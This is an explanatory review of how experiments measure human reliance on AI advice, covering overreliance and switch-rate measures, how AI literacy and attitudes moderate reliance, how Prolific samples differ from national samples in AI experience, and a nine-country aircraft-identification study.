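# How AI literacy, prior attitudes and culture of study participants affect measured reliance on AI

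## What reliance experiments measure and who takes part in them

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means acting on an AI system's advice, as when a doctor enters the diagnosis that a program suggests or a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, researchers in psychology, management and human-computer interaction run experiments in which people do short tasks with an AI aid that makes mistakes, and count how often people go along with the mistakes. They usually report the result as one percentage, the overreliance rate. Most participants come from paid online panels, whose members have more experience of AI than the general public. Panel members also differ among themselves in what they know about AI, how they feel about it and where they live. How far the overreliance rate holds outside the panels depends on whether these differences change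 how people respond to advice.

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people follow a system to save time or effort too. Trust and reliance are still loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

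### The advice design

The usual procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this order in 20 of them. Four showed the advice together with the task, and some of those four also used the three-step procedure.

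Schemmer and colleagues ran a fairly typical experiment. They recruited 200 people and gave each of them 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by paid writers. For each review, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise their judgment. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction. Participants learned the right answers for two practice reviews but not for the 16 main ones, and they were not told how accurate the AI was. They earned €5.83, plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

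The AI in that experiment was a real text classifier with an accuracy of 86%. A random sample of 16 reviews would have contained about two wrong predictions, too few to reveal much about any one participant, so Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews for which exactly half of the advice was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, scripted the advice instead of using a model. Their participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. On one meal in four, the simulated AI overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing another. The experimenters set the error rate in both studies, and scripting also let Buçinca and colleagues choose the kind of error.

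People often reach the AI's wrong answer unaided, so researchers ask for an initial answer to tell whether the advice persuaded a participant or merely matched what the participant already thought. A separate group that works without AI gives similar information for the whole sample. On the meals where the simulated AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues found that people without AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the wrong advice with a simple explanation.

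### The measures

Take an invented participant who judges 20 reviews as genuine or fake. The advice is right on 12 of them and wrong on 8.

| | Advice right (12 trials) | Advice wrong (8 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer already matched the advice | 7 | 3 |
| Initial answer differed, participant switched to the advice | 2 | 1 |
| Initial answer differed, participant kept it | 3 | 4 |

The standard measures follow from these counts.

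| Measure | Formula | Participant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | wrong-advice trials on which the participant follows the advice ÷ all wrong-advice trials | 4/8 = 50% |
| Underreliance rate | correct-advice trials on which the participant rejects the advice ÷ all correct-advice trials | 3/12 = 25% |
| Appropriate reliance | (correct advice accepted + wrong advice rejected) ÷ all trials | (9 + 4)/20 = 65% |
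| Switch rate | trials on which the participant changes the initial answer ÷ all trials | 3/20 = 15% |

Some studies, including *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), compute the switch rate only over trials where the person and the AI initially disagree. This makes sense because people rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), they did so in 0.68% of cases. By this measure, the invented participant has a switch rate of 3/10, or 30%.

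The choice of denominator matters even more for overreliance. Of the four wrong predictions that the participant accepted, three matched the participant's own initial answer. On the five trials with a right initial answer and wrong advice, the participant switched to the wrong answer only once, or 20% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues define relative self-reliance as the share of such trials on which the participant keeps the initial answer, here 4/5 or 80%. Their relative AI reliance is the share of trials with a wrong initial answer and correct advice on which the participant takes the advice, here 2/5 or 40%. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements, which gives an overreliance rate of 1/10. The same person therefore overrelies at a rate of 50%, 20% or 10%, and two published rates are comparable only if they share a denominator.

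Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 40 units toward the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward advice, although averaging their own estimate with that of one randomly chosen person would generally be more accurate. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. People gave the advice a weight of 0.30 when told it came from other participants and 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion,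 a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, but it isn't evidence of overreliance. The stranger weighed 164 pounds, so moving further toward the advice made the guesses better. The same weight on advice of 120 pounds would have made them worse.

### Following more and judging better

A participant who follows all advice has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero, and one who rejects all advice has the reverse. Neither distinguishes good advice from bad, since each follows correct and wrong advice equally often. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of correct advice a participant follows minus the share of wrong advice they follow. The invented participant above follows 75% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice, a gap of 25 percentage points.

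Appropriate reliance can hide this, because a person who follows everything scores exactly the accuracy of the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, each with an explanation. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% in the group with the bare verdict and 66.9% in the group with the fuller display, which looks like better judgment. The people with the fuller display, though, followed 77.4% of the correct advice against 67.8%, and overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice against 43.8%. The gap between following correct and following wrong advice hardly moved, from 11.6 points to 12.8. Following more pays when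 the advice is right three times in four. If the advice had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, appropriate reliance would have gone from 55.8% to 56.4%. (The drop in overriding wrong advice was itself too small for a test across all four groups in the experiment to separate from chance.)

The opposite pattern, keeping one's own answer whatever the AI predicts, is just as easy to misread. In the hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, and Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people could spot wrong advice. But when their own answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the same participants switched only 30% of the time, close to the 28% rate at which they switched from a right answer to wrong advice. A simpler reading is that they mostly stuck to their first guess. Participants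 who saw the highlighted words switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests a modest ability to tell the two apart.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally separate reliance, which they define as the probability that a person follows the AI, from the person's ability to tell cases apart. They compare people's results with the expected payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker on the same task, and split the shortfall into losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

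To show whether a trait makes participants more sceptical of AI or better at judging its advice, a study has to report underreliance as well as overreliance. Suppose that AI enthusiasts follow 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, while sceptics follow 60% and 40%. The sceptics overrely less, but they are no better at telling correct advice from wrong, since the gap between the two rates is 20 points in both groups. A trait that improved judgment would widen that gap, for example to 80% and 40%.

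### Predicting a level and changing an effect

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. Researchers measure it with a test or ask people to rate themselves. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from expertise in the task, since a physician may know a lot about medicine and little about machine learning. Prior attitudes are the feelings and expectations about AI that a person brings to the experiment, such as the general propensity to trust automation and the affinity for technology that He and colleagues measured. Culture means the norms and expectations that members of a country or community share. Experimenters commonly record it as the participant's country, which is a crude measure.

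A characteristic such as AI literacy may predict how much people rely on AI, or it may change how an interface affects their reliance. Suppose people with low literacy follow 50% of wrong advice and people with high literacy follow 30%, and an explanation lowers both figures by ten points. Literacy predicts overreliance, but the explanation helps both groups equally. Suppose instead that both groups start at 40%, and the explanation raises the figure to 55% for people with low literacy and lowers it to 30% for people with high literacy. Literacy then doesn't predict the starting level, but it does predict whether the explanation increases or reduces overreliance. Statisticians call a characteristic that changes an effect in this way a moderator. Writers on AI often use the word for anything that predicts reliance, which obscures a practical difference. If literacy only shifts the level, a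 finding from a study panel that one interface produces less overreliance than another should also hold for the public, even though the rates themselves won't. If literacy moderates the effect, the ranking of the interfaces may not hold either.

Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. They analysed data from 283 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel. When a participant's initial answer was right and the AI was wrong, people who reported prior experience with AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. Part of this difference is general scepticism, because the experienced group was also slightly less likely to accept correct advice (47.1% against 51.0%).

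The experiment also compared four interfaces, which showed no explanation, highlighted data, a bar chart, or a written explanation. With the written explanation, wrong advice misled 73.3% of the people without AI experience and 36.9% of those with it. In the statistical model of switching, the written explanation multiplied the odds that an inexperienced person would switch by about 6.5, and the odds for an experienced person by only about 1.8. Where the AI gave no explanation, experience made no detectable difference. If the two groups were spread evenly over the interfaces, a 36-point gap in a quarter of the sample could account for the whole eight-point difference between them. Experienced people may therefore be better at resisting misleading written explanations, rather than bad advice in general, since wrong advice with a bar chart still misled them 59% of the time. These results come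 from an exploratory analysis, and the estimate of how much experience changes the effect of explanations has a wide range of uncertainty.

Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice, for example by holding the suggestion back for 30 seconds. They also tested whether the effect depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys mental effort. On meals where the AI was wrong, the interfaces raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. Only the gain in the high group was statistically significant, but testing each group separately does not show that the two gains differ from each other. On the easier half of the task, finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%).

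### Online panels

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take paid studies. Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk are the best known. Researchers use panels because the alternatives are slow and expensive. Buçinca and colleagues say that judges and clinicians are hard to recruit, so they chose a nutrition task that lay people could do. They paid 260 people on Mechanical Turk $2.50 each for about 15 minutes. Panels also let researchers screen participants. Mishra and colleagues admitted only fluent German speakers in Germany or Austria who had bought or evaluated a used car, and excluded professional dealers.

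In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, with an average of 309 participants. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. This may not matter much for comparing two interfaces, because participants are randomly assigned to them. It matters more for the reliance rate itself when the result is supposed to describe professionals such as radiologists or loan officers.

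Another concern is whether participants pay attention. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. Yet their initial answers were right 65.5% of the time, close to the result of people who had done the task in a laboratory, and those who decided fastest were no less accurate than the rest. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously but skipped the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues could not tell whether people who use such a system in their work would read more closely.

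## How a Prolific sample differs from a national sample in experience of AI

In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI were much less likely to accept wrong advice that came with a written explanation, so a panel with many experienced users might show less overreliance than the public would. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation that surveys public attitudes to AI, has most directly measured how Prolific participants and the public differ in experience. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire in November and December 2024 to 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and allied survey panels and to 1,510 from Prolific.

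### What the quotas fixed

Both samples had quotas, which cap the number of participants from each demographic group so that the sample matches the census. The Ipsos quotas covered age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. Pauketat and colleagues chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option for the other sample. According to Prolific's help pages, the standard version of this option matches the census on age, sex and a simplified list of ethnic groups. It does not cover education or socio-economic status, which the company plans to add.

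| | Census | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 29% | 28% | 32% |
| Aged 55 or over | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 32% | 39% | 51% |
| Did not finish high school | 11% | 10% | 1% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | – | 29% | 64% |
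| Has talked about AI with friends or family | – | 34% | 59% |
| Owns an AI or robotic device | – | 29% | 43% |
| Works with AI | – | 19% | 31% |
| No experience of AI or robots | – | 48% | 16% |

(The published census shares for education add up to only 78%, apparently because they count children in the total. The table rescales them to 100%.)

The Prolific sample matched the census well on age and sex, and roughly on race. It had too few Hispanic participants, probably because the simplified list of racial groups includes White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other but not Hispanic. The match was worse on traits without a quota. Half of the sample had a degree, and it was more liberal, with an average of 2.83 against 3.14 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). Incomes were oddly low for such an educated group, possibly because some participants reported their own income and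 others their household's.

Almost half of the Ipsos sample had no experience of AI or robots, compared with about one in six of the Prolific sample. These are self-reports, and some look too high. For example, 32% of the Prolific sample and 15% of the Ipsos sample said they had read a book about the ethics or moral status of AI. But the Prolific sample reported more on every question about experience, including those whose answers are hard to misremember, such as whether a person works with AI.

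A quota on sex does little to correct this, because AI use varies little by sex. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a Prolific survey of public-sector workers in several countries, AI use varied far more with age, role and profession than with gender. Prolific's quotas do not cover profession, yet 93% of respondents in technology and digital services used AI, compared with 53% in social welfare and housing.

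### Age, with and without quotas

Researchers often describe Prolific's members as young, which is fair for samples with no quota for age. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), which set no demographic quotas, cautions that its 1,201 respondents from Prolific are probably biased towards young, left-leaning and highly educated people. In *Replication*, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) put 30 questions on privacy and security to two separate groups of 800 people from Prolific. In the group with a quota for gender only, 45% of people were under 30 and 2% were 65 or older, while each of these age groups makes up about 20% of US adults. In the other group, which used the representative option, 23% were under 30. The share of people under 35 in the Sentience Institute's sample was only three percentage points higher than in the census.

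With age quotas, a Prolific sample is no longer especially young, but it is still more educated and more liberal than the public. The quotas work less well for the oldest people because Prolific's top bracket is 55 and over, so a 56-year-old can take the place of an 80-year-old. According to Prolific, researchers can also lift the age limits on places that are still empty after 48 hours. In Tang and colleagues' representative sample, 12% of people were 65 or older instead of 20%, although Prolific has since changed its age brackets. Having too few of the oldest people matters for studies of AI because they are less likely to have used AI chatbots. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* cites a 2026 national survey in which 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used one, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

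The older people who do join Prolific are also unusual for their age. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, they knew much more about online security than other Americans over 50.

### Knowledge differs more than opinion

Tang and colleagues took their 30 questions from a national survey of 4,272 people that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, carried out in 2019. They also recruited 800 people from Mechanical Turk. They measured how much a panel's answers differed from the national ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, ignoring sign, between the shares of the two groups that gave each answer. On one factual question, 62.6% of the national sample answered correctly, 9.3% answered wrongly and 28.2% were not sure. In the gender-balanced Prolific group, the shares were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%. The distance is half of 24.0 + 6.5 +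 17.6, or about 24 points, which means that roughly a quarter of one group would have to change their answers for the two groups to match.

The representative Prolific group differed from the national sample by an average of only 5 points on perceptions, such as confidence that companies follow their own privacy policies. The average difference was 7 points both on beliefs about what rights people should have and on experiences such as having an account hijacked. It was 22 points on behaviour, mostly the use of social media, and 23 points on factual knowledge, where the Prolific respondents gave more correct answers and were less often unsure. The Mechanical Turk group differed from the national sample by 30 points on knowledge, but its respondents gave more wrong answers.

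The gap in knowledge also grew with age. It was 15 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 28 points for people over 50. It was also wider among people with less education, at 13 points for college graduates and 27 for people with a high school education or less. A quota can ensure that enough older people take part, but those who sign up for a survey website know more about technology than other people their age. Tang and colleagues weighted the answers by age, sex, education and race, but this did little to bring the Prolific groups closer to the national sample.

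The survey covered security rather than AI, and it dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT. But AI literacy is a form of technical knowledge, and the Prolific groups were least typical on questions about technical knowledge.

A German comparison found a similar pattern. GESIS, a social science institute, recruited 1,768 people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and another 800 through a national survey with random sampling. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), which uses answers from 2023, reports that regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common among the social-media recruits. It also expresses the gap on each answer as a percentage of the share in the random sample and averages these percentages. The average gap was 37% for ChatGPT use and 15% for four statements about AI, such as that it makes life better. This relative measure exaggerates differences on rare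 answers, and regular use was rare in 2023. The recruits also came from social media, not from a paid panel like Prolific. The finding that online recruitment shifted the figures for use more than those for opinion still carries over.

Mechanical Turk has since become hard to use for this kind of research. In a small test in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a detection method flagged 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk respondents as having used a language model to answer a short survey, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific. When a chatbot fills in a participant's answers, researchers learn little about how people respond to advice.

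### Why adjustment would not close the gap in attitudes

In the Sentience Institute's survey, the Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, even though Pauketat and colleagues had weighted each sample to the census on the characteristics its quotas covered. With samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question is enough to be significant, so the differences were common but not necessarily large. In a fairly typical case, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Fewer of them were unsure whether sentient AIs already exist (25%, compared with 38% of the Ipsos sample).

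The obvious explanation is that the Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more used to AI. If so, researchers could correct for it by giving more weight to the participants who resemble the missing part of the public. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured characteristics account for and a remainder:

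gap = sum over characteristics of (Ipsos average − Prolific average) × effect of the characteristic + remainder

A regression in each sample predicts the attitude from age, sex, income, politics, exposure to AI and other characteristics. It gives the effect of each characteristic, for example how many points higher or lower people with AI experience score when the other characteristics are equal. Pauketat and colleagues weighted the two samples equally when estimating these effects. The remainder is the part of the gap between the samples that persists among people with the same measured characteristics.

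Suppose a national sample averages 50 points on some attitude and a panel averages 40, and that 30% of the national sample and 60% of the panel have talked to an AI. If people who have talked to an AI score 5 points lower in both samples, the difference in experience explains (0.30 − 0.60) × (−5) = 1.5 points, or 15% of the gap. If they score 5 points higher instead, the explained part is −1.5 points, or −15%. Based on experience alone, the panel would then score 1.5 points above the national sample, so the unexplained part is 11.5 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap.

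The actual results resemble this second case more often than the first. Pauketat and colleagues decomposed the gaps in six attitude scores. Measured characteristics explained 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 7.6% of the gap in caution about artificial sentience, but the explained part was negative for the other four scores. For example, on a score for how much of a mind people see in AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample averaged 40.6. The explained part was −44%, so going by measured characteristics, Prolific participants should have scored about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, but they scored 5 points lower. Giving the Prolific sample the same make-up as the Ipsos sample would have widened the gap to about 7 points.

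Researchers also could not adjust for experience of AI as a single quantity, because different kinds of experience had opposite effects. Prolific participants' greater exposure to stories and news about AI accounted for 39% of the gap in perceived threat, since people with more exposure felt less threatened. The difference in direct experiences, such as having conversed with an AI, had an effect in the opposite direction equal to 60% of the gap. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that screening Prolific for people with little exposure to AI would not produce answers like those of the Ipsos sample. Reweighting a reliance rate similarly assumes that people with the same measured traits behave alike inside and outside the panel.

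This conclusion may not apply to reliance on AI, because none of the items asked people to act on AI advice. They concerned the moral status of AI and its risks, which most people have thought about very little, and reliance may depend more on measurable things such as knowledge of the task. Some of the 82% could also come from whatever was unusual about the Ipsos sample, which was recruited through Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo, whose members, like Prolific's, sign up to take surveys. Tang and colleagues compared Prolific with a randomly recruited sample and found that opinions on privacy nearly matched, though this may be because opinions about privacy are more stable than opinions about AI.

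### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The same doubt applies to the finding that only 29% of the Ipsos sample had conversed with an AI or robot. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* reported that 47% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The questions differ, and some people who have used ChatGPT may not think of it as a conversation. But if 47% is closer to the truth, the gap with Prolific's 64% was about 17 percentage points rather than 35.

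Later surveys still find a wide gap. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans through Prolific's representative option in August 2025, and 85% had used ChatGPT. Pew Research Center had surveyed a random national sample about six months earlier, and 34% had used it. Part of the difference comes from recruitment. Li and colleagues advertised the study under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people who use AI. This is a concern for reliance experiments too, because their advertisements often mention AI.

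Jofish Kaye of the chatbot company Inflection AI avoided that problem in *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* by telling people on Prolific only that the questions concerned their use of technology. Kaye also matched the sample to the census on sex, age and region. Of about 1,300 people who started, 85% had used a chatbot in the past week. National estimates of weekly AI use are well below that, but they vary. Ipsos (2026) found in March that 49% of adults had not used an AI service in the past week. Ipsos recruits the panel it used, KnowledgePanel, by probability sampling, unlike the panel in the Sentience Institute's study. In May, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reported that 65% had used AI in the past week, up from 52% in February according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). These estimates put weekly use roughly 20 to 35 percentage points higher on Prolific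 than nationally.

Tang and colleagues suggest that some people on panels may claim to use products because they fear that a survey will otherwise screen them out. Kaye's survey allows a rough check on such overclaiming because it listed an invented "barcode-based household multimedia system" among the devices. Sixty-four people, about 5% of those who started the survey, claimed to have used it. Overclaiming on that scale could explain only a small part of the difference.

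Prolific participants also use AI more often. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), half of 200 Prolific participants used a chatbot daily. Nationally, NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 21% of adults used AI daily in their personal lives in November 2025. The March Ipsos poll implies a lower figure of about 8% of all adults, since 16% of the people who had used AI that week had done so nearly every day.

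The public is catching up with Prolific participants, at least in having tried AI. According to NORC, the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from about half in April 2025 to 38% in November. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 40% in August 2024. The Sentience Institute's figures are two years old, and the share of its Ipsos sample with no experience of AI, then 48%, would almost certainly be smaller today. The difference in how often people use AI may last longer than the difference in whether they have tried it.

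Prolific participants have also had a lot of practice at taking studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared the people who answered its survey with Prolific's pool of about 102,000 active members in the United States. The two groups were similar on most demographic measures, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented among those who answered. Even in a representative sample, places go mostly to whoever comes first, which favours people who check the site often. Someone who has completed hundreds of studies may well have used an AI aid that an experimenter had scripted to be wrong, a warning that few users of real AI aids have had.

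## AI background and answer switching in a nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, argue that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people gain experience of it. In their experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than people with almost no background or an extensive one. A Prolific sample could therefore rely on AI more or less than the public does, and researchers would need to know where both groups fall on this inverted U to tell whether the sample's overreliance rate is too high or too low.

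### The task and the advice

The survey ran in 2022, with representative samples from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and with urban adults in China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell by three features, which were the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In the first five, participants could still see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden, which left people to guess.

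After the participant's first answer, a "team member" recommended friendly or enemy, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or still undergoing them (low confidence). Whether the advice was right was random. These three factors make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that the team could not reach them, so their first answer stood. On average, a participant therefore saw AI advice in four or five of the ten rounds.

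The AI's advice was right at random half the time, however well tested the AI sounded. It therefore contradicted about half of participants' first answers, regardless of their skill at the task. Since people rarely drop an answer the AI has confirmed, the switch rate could hardly exceed 50%. The average across all rounds with advice was 23%, so participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Doubling these switch rates makes them roughly comparable with those from studies that count only disagreements.

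### The background index

Horowitz and Kahn combined three scores into an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1:

background = 0.2 × knowledge + 0.4 × familiarity + 0.4 × experience

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeats the experiment with US Army cadets, includes the questions on AI background. Knowledge is the score on two quiz questions, one asking which of several statements about AI are true and the other asking for the main types of machine learning. Familiarity ranges from never having heard of AI, through hearing about it from friends or the news, to working in AI research. Experience combines programming with the use of everyday applications, such as translation websites, voice assistants and film recommendations. It also includes whether people realised that these applications use AI.

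Someone who scores 0.5 for knowledge, 0.2 for familiarity and 0.4 for experience has an AI background score of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. That is high, since the median was about 0.20 and three-quarters of people scored below 0.31. Knowledge has the smallest weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got full marks on both questions. The index is a loose measure of AI literacy because none of the questions test whether a person knows where AI systems go wrong, so a programmer who has never thought about AI errors can score well.

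### Where the curve peaks

In a chart of the raw switch rate after AI advice, switching rises with AI background from the lowest scores, peaks near the average score of about 0.22, falls until about 0.31 and then levels out.

The regression gives a different peak. It predicts the log-odds of switching, a transformation of the probability that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Its predictors are background, the square of background and a set of controls, including age, gender, education, country and practice results:

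log-odds of switching = 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background² + controls

At low background scores, the linear term outweighs the squared term, so predicted switching rises with the score. At higher scores, the squared term grows faster than the linear term, and predicted switching falls. The slope of the log-odds is 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 × background, so the curve peaks where background is 1.289 ÷ 3.094, or about 0.42. Replacing the index with each of its components in the same model gives similar curves.

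| Measure | Predicted switch rate at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The figure of 16% for the highest background needs care. Starting from 20% at a score of zero, the coefficients give the following rates.

| Background score | Position in the sample | Predicted switch rate |
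|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest | 20% |
| 0.20 | median | 23% |
| 0.31 | three-quarters score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | highest score anyone reached | 19% |
| 1 | nobody | 16% |

The 16% is the model's prediction for a perfect background score, which no participant achieved. For the best-informed participants, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Participants did reach the top of the knowledge curve, but only 25 of them got full marks on the quiz, and together they saw AI advice in roughly 110 rounds.

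The fitted curve rises across the scores of more than three-quarters of the sample, but in the raw chart switching already falls between scores of about 0.22 and 0.31. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to the controls, the adjustment for country and the method of calculating standard errors. The standard errors cannot be responsible, because they affect the uncertainty around a curve and not its shape. The formula itself probably matters. A curve with one squared term cannot rise, fall and then level out, so it can only approximate that pattern. If its rise slows, it must also turn down somewhere, even if the data do not. Fitting one line to the people below the supposed peak and another to the people above it would be a stronger test.

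The regression also uses fewer people than the chart. It covers 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, because it includes political views and attitudes to AI, and many participants have no score for one or the other. The questions about attitudes to AI offered "I don't know" as an answer. People who choose it probably have the least AI background, so the curve may be missing many people at its left end.

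The total effect of AI background is also modest. In a simpler model of the same rounds, women switched 3.5 percentage points more often than men, a gap equal to about most of the rise from the bottom of the background curve to its top. If the average background were 0.2 in the public and 0.4 on an online panel, the fitted curve would predict switch rates of 23% and 25%, a difference that would hardly matter for a headline figure.

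### Good switches and bad switches

Horowitz and Kahn treat switching after AI advice as a sign of automation bias, their term for relying too much on an automated system, but a switch can also correct a mistake. Suppose a participant answers 100 rounds and gets 60 right before seeing any advice. If half of the advice is right, it might correct 20 of the 40 wrong answers and contradict 30 of the 60 right ones. A switch rate of 25% could then consist of 20 switches to correct advice and 5 to wrong advice, for a final score of 75. It could also consist of 25 switches to wrong advice, for a final score of 35, and the inverted U would look the same.

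In the harder rounds, switching to wrong advice could still be reasonable. A feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice, and the adviser had been described as extensively tested.

One chart in the paper's appendix does separate good switches from bad ones. It covers switches from a wrong answer to correct advice and from a right answer to wrong advice, and shows what share were improvements. Among people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, the share rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence than the main curve that background goes with sounder judgment, though again there were few people at the top of the range. The share also depends on skill at the task. If someone is right only 40% of the time at first and gives way at random when contradicted, 60% of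 their switches will be good without any judgment on their part.

### The Dunning–Kruger reading

Horowitz and Kahn explain the shape as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do worst at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. Carmen Sanchez and Dunning later studied beginners, whose confidence can grow faster than their skill. On this account, someone who knows nothing about AI is wary of it, someone who knows a little thinks they understand it and trusts it too much, and an expert knows its limits. The idea has reached policymakers. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that a little familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident about what it can do, and they recommend standards for what users must understand.

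However, the aircraft experiment did not measure overconfidence. That would require comparing how much people think they know, or how well they think they did, with their results on a test. Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Knowing* with 506 people who judged the accuracy of AI-generated health information, and found a systematic mismatch between perceived and actual performance. Without such a comparison, the rising part of the curve could have other explanations. People who pay little attention to a survey probably do badly on its quiz and also leave their first answers as they are, which would produce low background and low switching together even if wariness of AI played no role.

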